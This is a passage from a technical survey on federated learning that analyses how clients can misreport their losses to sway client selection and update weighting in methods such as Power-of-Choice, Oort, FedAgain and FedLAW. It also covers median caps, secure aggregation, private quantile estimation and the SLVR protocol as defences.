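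If that client plans to send a poisoned update, it only needs to be selected. Assumpcao and Villas found that accuracy can fail to recover from a severe attack, even after several rounds without another.

*A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) explains that selecting clients creates a vulnerability. A server can use selection to keep malicious clients out, but those clients can change their behaviour or data to look more attractive. The problem extends beyond reported losses. One rule in the survey picks the clients with the smallest updates, so an attacker can plant a backdoor in very small steps and rank ahead of honest clients. Rewards have the same weakness. *ACE* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2024) notes that clients can lie to any method that scores their contributions from what they say about themselves.

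### Selecting clients with high losses

A high loss suggests that a client has data the model has not yet learned, so training on that data should improve the model more. Cho, Wang and Joshi (2020), in *Client Selection in Federated Learning*, turned this idea into a method called Power-of-Choice.

1. The server draws d candidates at random, favouring those with larger datasets.
2. It sends them the current model, and each candidate returns its loss.
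3. The m candidates with the highest losses train the model. The server breaks ties at random.

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, training was up to three times as fast as with random selection, and test accuracy was 10% higher. Their theory splits the remaining error into two parts. The first shrinks with every round, and shrinks faster the more strongly selection favours high-loss clients. The second may never disappear, because a model trained mostly on those clients can settle on a different solution from one trained on all clients, but they found that it can be negligible in practice.

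Under this rule, the server does not check the reported losses, so a client that reports an enormous one trains every time it is a candidate. If the server draws 30 candidates from 100 clients with equal datasets and selects 10 of them to train, the client's chance of training in a given round rises from 10% to 30%.

The effect is worse with several liars. If a share ε of clients report enormous losses, they get, on average, εd/m of the training places, up to all of them. In this example, 20% of clients would get 60% of the places. That is enough to control a median of the model updates, which would normally withstand attacks from 20% of clients. An attacker can therefore use false performance reports to defeat a robust rule for updates without adding any clients.

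A client can also report a falsely low loss. If its owner wants the finished model without spending battery power on training, the client can report a loss of 0, and the server will almost never pick it.

Watching each client's loss history, as FL-LTD does, would not reliably expose such clients. In the experiment by Bhaskar and colleagues, the attacker reported honestly during a warm-up phase and then began to lie, which produced spikes. A client that adds the same amount to its loss in every round produces no spike.

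#### Oort's safeguards

Oort, which also favours clients with high losses, gives each client a score of

N √(average squared loss),

where N is the client's number of examples, and lowers the score of clients that are too slow. The losses come from the client's most recent training, so a client has to take part once before it can inflate its score. The server reserves some places for clients it has never tried, 90% of them at first and about 20% later on.

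Besides capping scores at about the 95th percentile, *Oort* protects the remaining places in two ways:

- The server stops choosing a client by score once that client has taken part more than ten times.
- It does not simply take the highest scores. It admits every client whose score is at least 95% of the score needed for a place, and then draws among them at random, with higher scores more likely to win.

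Suppose 10,000 clients have scores and the server has 80 places to fill. The cap gives the top 500 clients the same score, so a liar among them has at most about a 16% chance of being selected each round, ignoring the adjustments for speed and for how long ago a client last took part. Purely random selection would give each client a 0.8% chance, so the cap still lets a liar have up to 20 times that chance. In general, if a share q of clients reach the cap, the advantage is at most 1/q.

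At 16% per round, the liar reaches the limit on selections after about 70 rounds. The limit is useful where accounts are hard to create, but elsewhere an attacker can open a new account and start again. The limit also removes honest clients with difficult data, whom this kind of selection is meant to favour.

Once more than 5% of clients lie, they control the cap, and the other two safeguards give little protection. If 1,000 of the 10,000 clients report the same enormous loss, they fill all 80 places. Each can be selected up to ten more times, so together they could keep filling every place for about 125 rounds.

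#### Tests with corrupted clients

Oort's developers tested it on photographs spread over more than 14,000 clients. On some clients, they changed every training label to a random wrong category, which gave those clients artificially high losses. Oort still did better than random selection at every level of corruption.

These clients reported the losses they actually measured. A client that invents its loss can report one that reaches the cap every time, whereas the loss of a client with bad labels may fall short of it. The test is therefore good evidence that Oort copes with bad data, but weaker evidence that it copes with deliberate lies. The difference may be small while liars are few, because a client gains nothing by reporting a loss above the cap.

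In another test, the developers added random noise to the scores, with a standard deviation of up to five times the average score, and Oort again beat random selection. But noise affects all clients alike and at worst makes selection by loss nearly random, whereas a client that lies always pushes its own score in the same direction.

### Giving more weight to clients with low losses

Corrupted data usually raise the loss, so many defences give more weight to clients with low losses, whereas Power-of-Choice favours clients with high ones. Under these defences, a client can gain influence by under-reporting its loss. The lower limit of 0 restricts how far such a report can shift a mean, but it is little help if the server divides by the loss, because a report near 0 then produces a very large weight.

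#### FedAgain

Reyes-Amezcua, Lopez-Tiro and colleagues (2026), in *FedAgain*, describe a system that lets hospitals train a model together to identify types of kidney stone from endoscope images. Each hospital measures the current model's loss E on its own validation data, trains the model, and sends back both the loss and the new model. The server computes the distance D between the new model and the one it sent out. The hospital's trust score is

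T = 1/(E × D + 0.001),

and its weight in the average is its share of the total trust.

In the paper's example, a hospital with a loss of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8 has a trust score of about 5, while one with a loss of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6 has a score of about 3.3. Suppose a federation has nine hospitals of the first kind and one of the second, which under-reports its loss.

| Loss reported by the tenth hospital | Its trust score | Its weight in the average |
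|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 3.3 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 16 | 27% |
| 0.01 | 143 | 76% |
| 0 | 1,000 | 96% |

The server multiplies the reported loss by the distance between the hospital's model and the shared one, so a report of 0 gives a trust score of 1,000 whatever the distance. A hospital could send an arbitrarily damaging model and still get almost all of the weight.

Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues present FedAgain as protection against both malicious clients and poor images, but the stress tests they describe vary how many images are corrupted and how badly. Corrupted images raise the loss an honest hospital reports and so lower its trust, as intended. The tests do not cover a hospital that lies about its loss.

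#### FedLAW

FedLAW also favours clients that report low losses, but it uses a second source of evidence that a low report cannot cancel. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues designed it in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) for federations in which every client takes part in every round, such as groups of hospitals or banks. All clients start with equal weights.

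1. Each client sends its gradient, which tells the server how to change the model to lower that client's loss. The server combines the gradients using the current weights and makes a trial model.
2. Each client measures the trial model and returns its loss and a new gradient.
3. The server gives client i a score of w_i + β(αa_i − f_i), where w_i is its current weight and f_i its reported loss. The alignment a_i measures how well the client's first gradient agrees with the weighted combination of everybody's new gradients. It is negative if they point in opposite directions. The constants α and β are step sizes.
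4. The server keeps the clients with the highest scores and sets the weights of the others to zero. It then adjusts the remaining weights so that they add up to 1 and none exceeds a fixed cap.
5. It applies the new weights to the gradients from step 1 to produce the next model.

Under-reporting the loss by 0.1 raises a client's score by 0.1β. To outrank an honest client with the same weight, an attacker must report a loss lower than the honest client's by more than its disadvantage in alignment, α(a_honest − a_attacker). For example, if the honest client has a loss of 0.50 and αa is 0.20 for that client and −0.20 for the attacker, the attacker must report a loss below 0.10.

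Parsa and colleagues tested this kind of attack on handwritten digits with 200 clients and highly skewed data. The 80 malicious clients (40%) reversed their gradients and added a little random noise. They all reported the same loss, which was between zero and one standard deviation below the honest clients' mean. Their average weight fell from 0.005 to below 0.0001 in every case. This took about 22 rounds with no under-reporting and about 28 when they under-reported by 0.3 or 1 standard deviation.

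#### Why alignment decides the outcome

An attacker can report any loss it likes, but it can't improve its alignment without changing the gradient that does the damage. Another comparison in the paper supports this explanation. With ten clients, four of them malicious, the researchers tested a version that set the weights from reported losses alone. When attackers reversed their gradients but reported normal losses, this version took longer than FedLAW to suppress them and reached a lower final accuracy.

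Alignment works only while honest clients hold most of the weight. If all clients have equal weight and would honestly report the same gradient, but 40% reverse theirs, the combined gradient is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the honest one. It still points the right way. If the attackers held 60% of the weight, the combined gradient would be −0.2 times the honest one, and the honest clients would look misaligned.

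Attackers can also do much harm while keeping their gradients close to the honest ones. Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW on photographs in 100 classes against an attack called "Little Is Enough", in which malicious clients construct their gradients from the statistics of the honest ones. With moderately skewed data, FedLAW's accuracy was 41% when 10% of clients were malicious and 7.5% when 40% were. With highly skewed data and 40% malicious clients, it was 1%, no better than guessing. These results contradict the paper's argument that such attacks are too weak to do much harm.

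#### Larger under-reports

The test stopped at one standard deviation because, according to Parsa and colleagues, the server could easily filter out losses 1.5 or 2 standard deviations below the mean. With 40% of clients lying, this is doubtful. Suppose the honest losses are normally distributed and all 80 attackers report the same low number. They pull down the mean of all 200 reports and increase the standard deviation. However low their number is, it is never more than about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, so a filter set at 1.5 would not remove their reports.

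The researchers also suggest a filter based on the median absolute deviation, the median distance of the reports from their median, but it does no better here. If the attackers report a loss two standard deviations below the honest mean, their distance from the median becomes the median distance. After the usual conversion to standard deviations, their reports appear only 0.7 standard deviations below the median.

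The delay was about the same for under-reports of 0.3 and 1 standard deviation, so larger ones may not change the outcome either. But that depends on alignment, because the filter would not stop them.

### Claims that the server can check

Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) present a system for paying clients in *MURIM*. Their tests include "liars", clients that misstate their computing power or the amount of noise they add to their updates for privacy. The liars do not misreport their losses, which play no part in the payments.

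The server can check a client's claimed computing power by timing its work. It divides the amount of work by the claimed power, adds a fixed overhead, and compares the result with the time the client took. A client that claims twice its real power takes about twice as long as expected. The check can't catch a fast client that claims to be slow, because the client can wait before sending its result.

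To check the privacy noise, the server calculates each client's contribution from its update and tests whether that contribution falls in a normal range set from the quartiles of all contributions. The quartiles resist a small minority of extreme values, but attackers who control more than a quarter of the values can move one quartile as far as they like. The server multiplies the results of the two checks to get a reliability score and drops clients that score too low.

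With 100 clients, ten of them dishonest, and evenly mixed data, the server dropped all the dishonest clients and no honest ones. Skewed data made it harder to set the threshold for dropping clients. On handwritten digits, the most lenient threshold kept an average of 1.6 dishonest clients and dropped no honest ones, while the strictest dropped every dishonest client and an average of 3.8 honest ones. On an income dataset, the strictest threshold dropped ten of the 90 honest clients.

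Madabushi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot formally guarantee that clients will report truthfully or that the system can withstand coordinated lies. Their results also provide little evidence about false losses, because a client can return an invented loss as quickly as a real one. To check losses in the same way, a server needs something else to measure, such as the signed logs that Sentinel records.

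### What a median can still do

When a client's own report determines its treatment, the median can still provide a reference point and cap how much the client can gain by lying.

In FedAgain, the server could treat every reported loss below the median as equal to the median. In the example with ten hospitals, the median is 0.25 even if the tenth hospital reports 0, so that hospital's trust score would be 6.6 and its weight 13%. This is still almost double the 7% it would get by reporting honestly, but it could no longer take over the model. However, a hospital with an honestly low loss would also lose its advantage.

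Power-of-Choice could cap reported losses at the candidates' median. Half of the candidates would then tie for the training places, and the server would draw among them at random. By the 1/q rule, a liar could at most double its chance of training. In the earlier example, the 20% of clients that lied would get 40% of the places instead of 60%. But the server would no longer favour the clients with the highest losses over those just above the median, so it would probably lose some of the gain in speed.

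A cap reduces what a client can gain by lying but doesn't remove the incentive to lie. To remove it, the server must base a client's treatment on numbers that the client does not supply. When weighting updates, the server can measure each one on its own data, as Kritharakis and colleagues do. It can also ask several other clients to measure each update and take the median of their reports, provided most of them are honest. However, the extra evaluations take time and communication, and clients with skewed data may misjudge a good update.

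This doesn't work for selection by loss, because only the client can measure how well the model does on its own data. The server can instead select by group, for example by finding the camera type with the highest median loss and drawing clients with that camera at random. A client that exaggerates its loss then gains no advantage over others in its group. As with any subgroup median, this works only if dishonest clients are a minority of the group and cannot choose which group they join.

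## Computing a robust summary without seeing individual reports

Every method so far lets the server read each report, even if it doesn't know who sent it. Under secure aggregation, which FPP uses for model updates, the server sees only a sum. It can divide that sum by the number of reports to get a mean, but it can't get a median from that sum.

The simplest option is to hide the updates and leave the losses visible. *Device Heterogeneity in Federated Learning* (Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues, 2020) describes a system in which each device openly sends its loss, the server keeps the devices above a chosen quantile, and secure aggregation protects only their updates. A loss reveals far less than an update with millions of parameters, but a high loss still shows that a client's data are unusual, which a group of hospitals, for example, may not want to reveal.

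### What a hidden sum conceals

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to hide each client's value behind random numbers that cancel out when the server adds the values. Every pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts. Suppose clients A, B and C have losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. A and B agree on 5.1, A and C on 2.7, and B and C on 3.9, and the first client in each pair adds the number. The server receives 8.6, −0.2 and −5.4, which add up to the correct total of 3.0. The real protocol uses whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so each masked value looks random. The protocol still works if up to a third of the clients drop out.

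The total doesn't determine the median. The nine honest losses in the running example add up to 9.00 and have a median of 1.00. Eight losses of 0.75 and one of 3.00 also add up to 9.00, but their median is 0.75.

Hiding the reports also makes lying easier. If one of the nine clients reports 3.46, just enough to trigger a rollback, the server can't distinguish this from a general decline. If the client reports a trillion, the server can detect that something is wrong but not who caused it. The wrap-around also allows negative losses, because adding R − 3 has the same effect as subtracting 3. By effectively reporting −3, one client can hide damage of up to 83% from a server using the mean, compared with 44% for a report of 0. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that clients follow the protocol, so their design has no defence against false reports.

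*Prio* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh, 2017) adds that defence. Each client splits its value into random shares, one for each of a few servers, and attaches a proof that the value lies in the permitted range. The servers can check the proof together without learning the value. The value stays private if at least one server is honest, but all the servers must be honest to guarantee a correct result. With five servers, Prio handled submissions 5.7 times more slowly than a system without any privacy, while a system using conventional proofs was 267 times slower. *Armadillo* (2025) describes secure aggregation with input validation for a single server.

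With such proofs, the server can enforce the cap of 1.79 from the earlier example without seeing the losses. But a client can still lie within the permitted range, and the result is still a mean.

### Finding the median by counting

The server can find the median with yes-or-no queries. It sends a threshold c, and each client returns 1 if its loss is at most c and 0 otherwise. Secure aggregation adds up the answers. With nine clients, the median is at most c if the total is at least five, and above c otherwise. The server then repeats the query with the midpoint of the remaining range as the new threshold.

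For the nine honest losses and a starting range of 0 to 2, the search goes as follows.

| Threshold c | Clients answering yes | Median lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5 | 0 and 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 and 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 and 1.0 |
| 0.875 | 1 | 0.875 and 1.0 |
| 0.9375 | 3 | 0.9375 and 1.0 |
| 0.96875 | 4 | 0.96875 and 1.0 |

Each question halves the range, so two more would narrow it to less than 0.01. To find another percentile, the server compares the count with a different number.

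*Secure Computation of the kth-Ranked Element* (Aggarwal, Mishra and Pinkas, 2004) proposed this kind of search for organisations that want a figure such as the median salary across several universities. Its protocol reveals only whether the total is too high or too low. With ordinary secure aggregation, the server also sees the counts, so in the example it learns that two clients have losses between 0.875 and 0.9375.

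The drawback of asking several questions is that phones may go offline between them. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024), which describes a system for collecting statistics from devices, strongly prefers methods that need only one or a few rounds of collection. The server can get the same precision from a single message from each client if it divides the range from 0 to 2 into 64 equal bins. Each client sends a list of 64 numbers, with a 1 for the bin that contains its loss and 0 elsewhere. The sum of the lists is a histogram, which the server can use to find the bin that contains the median.

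Computing the exact median in every case requires each client to send a long message. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh prove that if n clients hold whole numbers from 1 to n, each must send a list whose length grows at least as fast as n/log n. For performance reports, however, an error of 0.03 in the median is usually harmless.

### What liars can do to the counts

An unchecked client could answer 1,000 instead of 1 and make every threshold look too high. If each client must prove that its answer is 0 or 1, m lying clients can change the count by at most m.

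This gives the same protection as an ordinary median. Suppose m of nine clients lie and the search ends with a range from a to b. At most four clients said yes at a, so at most 4 + m would have said yes if all had answered honestly. The honest loss in position 5 + m, counting from the smallest, is therefore above a. At least five said yes at b, so at least 5 − m would have done so honestly, and the honest loss in position 5 − m is at most b. The final range therefore overlaps the interval between those two honest losses. The liars can move the median by at most m places, plus an error no larger than the width of the final range.

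The proof holds even if a client's answers contradict each other. A client might say that its loss is above 1.0 and then below 0.5, but it gains nothing by doing so. If any pattern of answers lets liars make the search end in a particular range, they can get the same result by all pretending to have one fixed loss inside that range. They would then say no at its lower end and yes at its upper end, which are the most helpful answers at both. In the example, the client with a loss of 1.20 can do no better than always answer yes. The search then ends between 0.9375 and 0.96875, consistent with the earlier result that this client can pull the median down only to 0.96.

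Aggarwal and colleagues do check consistency, because each participant holds a whole database and reports how many entries lie on each side of the threshold. Their protocol rejects counts that no single database could produce.

The server should put all the questions in one search to the same clients, because a single wrong majority answer is enough to exclude the true median. If 20% of clients are dishonest and the server draws nine new evaluators for each of six questions, at least one group has a dishonest majority in 11% of searches, compared with 2% if the same nine answer every question.

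### One question per round

A server that evaluates the model every round can spread the search over training. Andrew, Thakkar and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Learning with Adaptive Clipping*, developed a rule for this to track the median size of clients' updates, which they needed as a limit for shrinking large ones. The same rule can track the median loss. The server keeps an estimate C, asks each evaluator whether its loss is at most C, and updates the estimate:

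C ← C·exp(−η(b̄ − ½)).

Here b̄ is the share answering yes, and η sets the step size. If more than half say yes, C is too high and the rule lowers it.

The rule follows from the fact that the median is the value with the smallest average distance to the reports. Half the average distance from C to the reports has a slope of b̄ − ½, so each round moves C one step downhill. The exponential makes each step proportional to C, which helps when the first guess is far off.

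With the nine honest losses, η = 0.2 and C = 1.00, five clients report yes and C falls to 0.989. At that value only four report yes, and C returns to 1.00. If the client with a loss of 1.20 always reports yes, C settles around 0.96.

The rule acts as a median across clients because it uses only whether a report is above or below C, not how far away it is. It also smooths C over rounds, because each round moves C only a small step from its old value. This step has a fixed maximum size, unlike the step of an exponential average. With η = 0.2, C rises by at most 10.5% in a round, even if every answer is false.

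That maximum also applies to honest answers. The table shows the effect of η for nine evaluators, starting from C = 1.00. The last column covers both a real collapse, in which every honest loss stays well above 1.25, and the case where every evaluator answers falsely.

| η | Largest effect of one liar per round | Largest rise in C per round | Rounds until C passes 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 9 |
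| 0.2 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 3 |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 28% | 1 |

A smaller η protects against more bad rounds in a row, but it delays the response to a real drop in performance by the same number of rounds. A larger drop doesn't shorten the delay. With η = 0.2, C passes 1.25 in the third round whether losses rise by 40% or tenfold, and after a tenfold rise it needs about 23 rounds to reach the new level.

Andrew and colleagues tested their rule on six federated tasks with 100 clients per round. On five, limiting updates to the tracked median worked about as well as the best fixed limit chosen in hindsight. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) reports using the rule with η = 0.2 for Google's keyboard. The estimate stabilized in one case, but a German model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds. In the Gboard training, C also determined how much noise the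 server added to the model, so a high starting value could do lasting damage. A tracked loss would not affect training this way.

### Adding noise for privacy

Even a sum or a median can reveal something about one client, for example if somebody compares the results with and without that client's report. Differential privacy limits this by adding random noise. It guarantees that changing one client's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^κ, where κ is the privacy budget (papers usually write ε). A smaller κ means more privacy and more noise.

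The noise must be proportional to the largest change one client could make to the result. For a mean of n losses capped at 1.79, this change is 1.79/n. With κ = 1, the usual Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 0.28 for nine evaluators, which is more than the rollback margin of 0.25, but only 0.008 for 300.

Adding noise directly to a median is much worse. If half of the other clients report 0 and half report 1.79, the last client decides which of the two is the median, however many clients there are, so the noise would have to hide a change of 1.79. Counts avoid this problem because one client changes each count by only one. The budget has to be split across six questions, so with κ = 1 the noise in each count has a standard deviation of 8.5 clients. That makes a search among nine evaluators useless. Among 300 with the spread of 0.12 used earlier, it typically shifts the median by just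 under 0.01, about as much as the noise in the capped mean. The single-message version also has to split the budget. *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) describes histograms with several layers of bins, in which each client divides its budget equally across the layers.

Asking only one question per round requires less noise per round, although all rounds still share a total budget. Andrew and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation equal to one twentieth of the number of clients. With η = 0.2, this noise rarely moves C by more than 2% in a round.

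#### Noise that helps liars

If clients don't trust the server to add the noise, each can randomise its own answer, giving the true one with probability e^κ/(1 + e^κ) and the opposite otherwise. Liars needn't randomise, which gives them extra influence. Suppose that every honest loss is below the threshold and a share m of the clients falsely says no. The share of yes answers is then (1 − m)e^κ/(1 + e^κ), which drops below one half when

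m > (1 − e^(−κ))/2.

The median's breakdown point therefore falls from 50% to 32% for κ = 1 and to 20% for κ = 0.5. Noise that the server adds to the total doesn't have this effect.

Randomised answers also require many more clients. Aamand, Boninsegna and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Protocols for Distributed Private Quantile Estimation*, ask each client one question and choose each threshold based on earlier answers. Their method needs on the order of log B/(κ²α²) clients, where B is the number of possible values and α is the permitted error as a share of clients. They prove that no method of this kind can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Leaving out the constant, the formula gives about 6,700 clients for B = 64, κ = 0.5 and α = 5%. Methods that fix all their questions in advance need even more.

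With several servers, the noise can be much smaller. *Piquantε* (2025) describes a system in which each client splits a single message between two servers. The system estimated five quantiles of a million records in under a minute, with errors about 10,000 times smaller than when clients randomised their own data.

#### How much noise a server can afford

Kuo and colleagues measured how noisy evaluation affects the choice of training settings. Their server compared 16 candidates by mean accuracy, and all clients reported truthfully. With skewed data but no privacy noise, evaluating on very few clients raised the final model's error rate by up to 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 2 points on the other three datasets. Evaluating on about 100 clients gave results close to those from evaluating on all clients.

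Privacy noise did far more damage. With κ = 1 for the whole search and fewer than 1% of clients sampled, the server on every dataset chose about as well as it would have at random. With κ = 0.1, it often failed on CIFAR-10 even when all 100 clients reported, and on the other datasets it needed reports from at least 30% of clients. The noise is large because 16 evaluations share the privacy budget. Even with 100 clients and κ = 1, the noise in each mean accuracy has a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which hides most differences between candidates.

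More elaborate search methods degraded most because they evaluate candidates more often. On each dataset, the method that did best without noise became the worst with 1% of clients and a generous budget of κ = 100. Kuo and colleagues didn't test medians, but finding a median by counting would divide the budget in the same way, and each candidate would require several questions.

### SLVR: testing models on hidden data

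Secure multi-party computation can sort as well as add. Several computers hold random shares of everyone's inputs and can jointly carry out any agreed calculation while seeing only the final result. *SLVR* (Choi, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) uses this to test each client's model on other clients' data, so the server doesn't need its own test set.

Suppose that m_c of the m clients may be malicious. A round goes as follows.

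1. Each client sends shares of its update and of some validation examples to the computing nodes.
2. For each client, the nodes pick a committee of 2m_c + 1 clients, so that honest clients are in the majority.
3. They measure how much more accurate the client's model is than the previous shared model on each member's examples.
4. They sort these gains, discard the m_c/2 highest and lowest, and average the rest into a score.
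5. They keep the models with the best scores, dropping m_c of them, and also exclude any whose update is much larger than the median size.
6. They add up the remaining models and reveal only the total.

The nodes calculate the accuracies themselves, so a client can't invent a number, but it can supply false examples. Choi and colleagues allow for the worst case by letting malicious clients set their scores directly, at +1 for each other's models and −1 for honest clients' models. They prove that no false examples could help the attackers more than these scores do.

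The trimming protects against fewer malicious members than the committee's honest majority suggests. With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, a committee has 21 members, and the nodes discard the five highest and five lowest gains. About one random committee in 200 contains six or more malicious clients. One false −1 then remains among the 11 gains and lowers the score by about 0.09, which may be enough to exclude a good model. The median of all 21 gains would withstand false reports even if all ten malicious clients were on the committee.

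This is rare enough that it did little harm in the experiments. The table gives accuracies after 500 rounds with ten malicious clients out of 100. Each defence faced an attack designed against it.

| Dataset | SLVR | Best of four other defences |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| Clothing | 83.0% | 79.8% |
| House numbers | 83.6% | 43.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.3% | 29.1% |

Against simpler attacks, such as flipped labels, all the defences did about equally well in most cases. The four defences other than SLVR check only an update's size or direction, so the results show the value of testing models on data. They don't include a comparison between SLVR and a median of the updates.

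SLVR also coped with real changes in clients' data. Choi and colleagues started with 100 clients that held images of handwritten digits and regularly switched 20 of them to photographs of house numbers. Defences with limits based on the old data rejected the switched clients' updates as too large. SLVR, with its own size check turned off, accepted useful updates because the committees' examples had changed too.

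#### What it costs

Choi and colleagues measured the time and data transfer required on one laptop that simulated three nodes, with ten validation examples per client. For a small network with 60,000 parameters and ten clients, testing the models took 13 seconds over a simulated fast local connection and 110 seconds over a slower long-distance one. For a network with 11 million parameters and 20 clients, it took 7 minutes over the fast connection and 58 minutes over the slow one, and the size check transferred another 9.6 gigabytes. The tests and the size check are repeated every round. The accuracy experiments had 100 clients, which means 2,100 model tests per round, compared with 100 in the largest timing experiment. The nodes could run many of these tests in parallel, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that larger federations remain a problem.

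Most of this effort goes into running hidden models on hidden data. Sorting the 20 final scores and selecting the best took under 3 seconds locally and 24 seconds over the long-distance connection, with less than a megabyte of traffic. Computing only the exact median of clients' reported losses takes little more than such a sort. The timings assume that the nodes follow the protocol, and the privacy guarantee requires most of them to be honest, so the federation has to find several operators who won't collude. With a single server, counting answers to threshold questions is still simpler.
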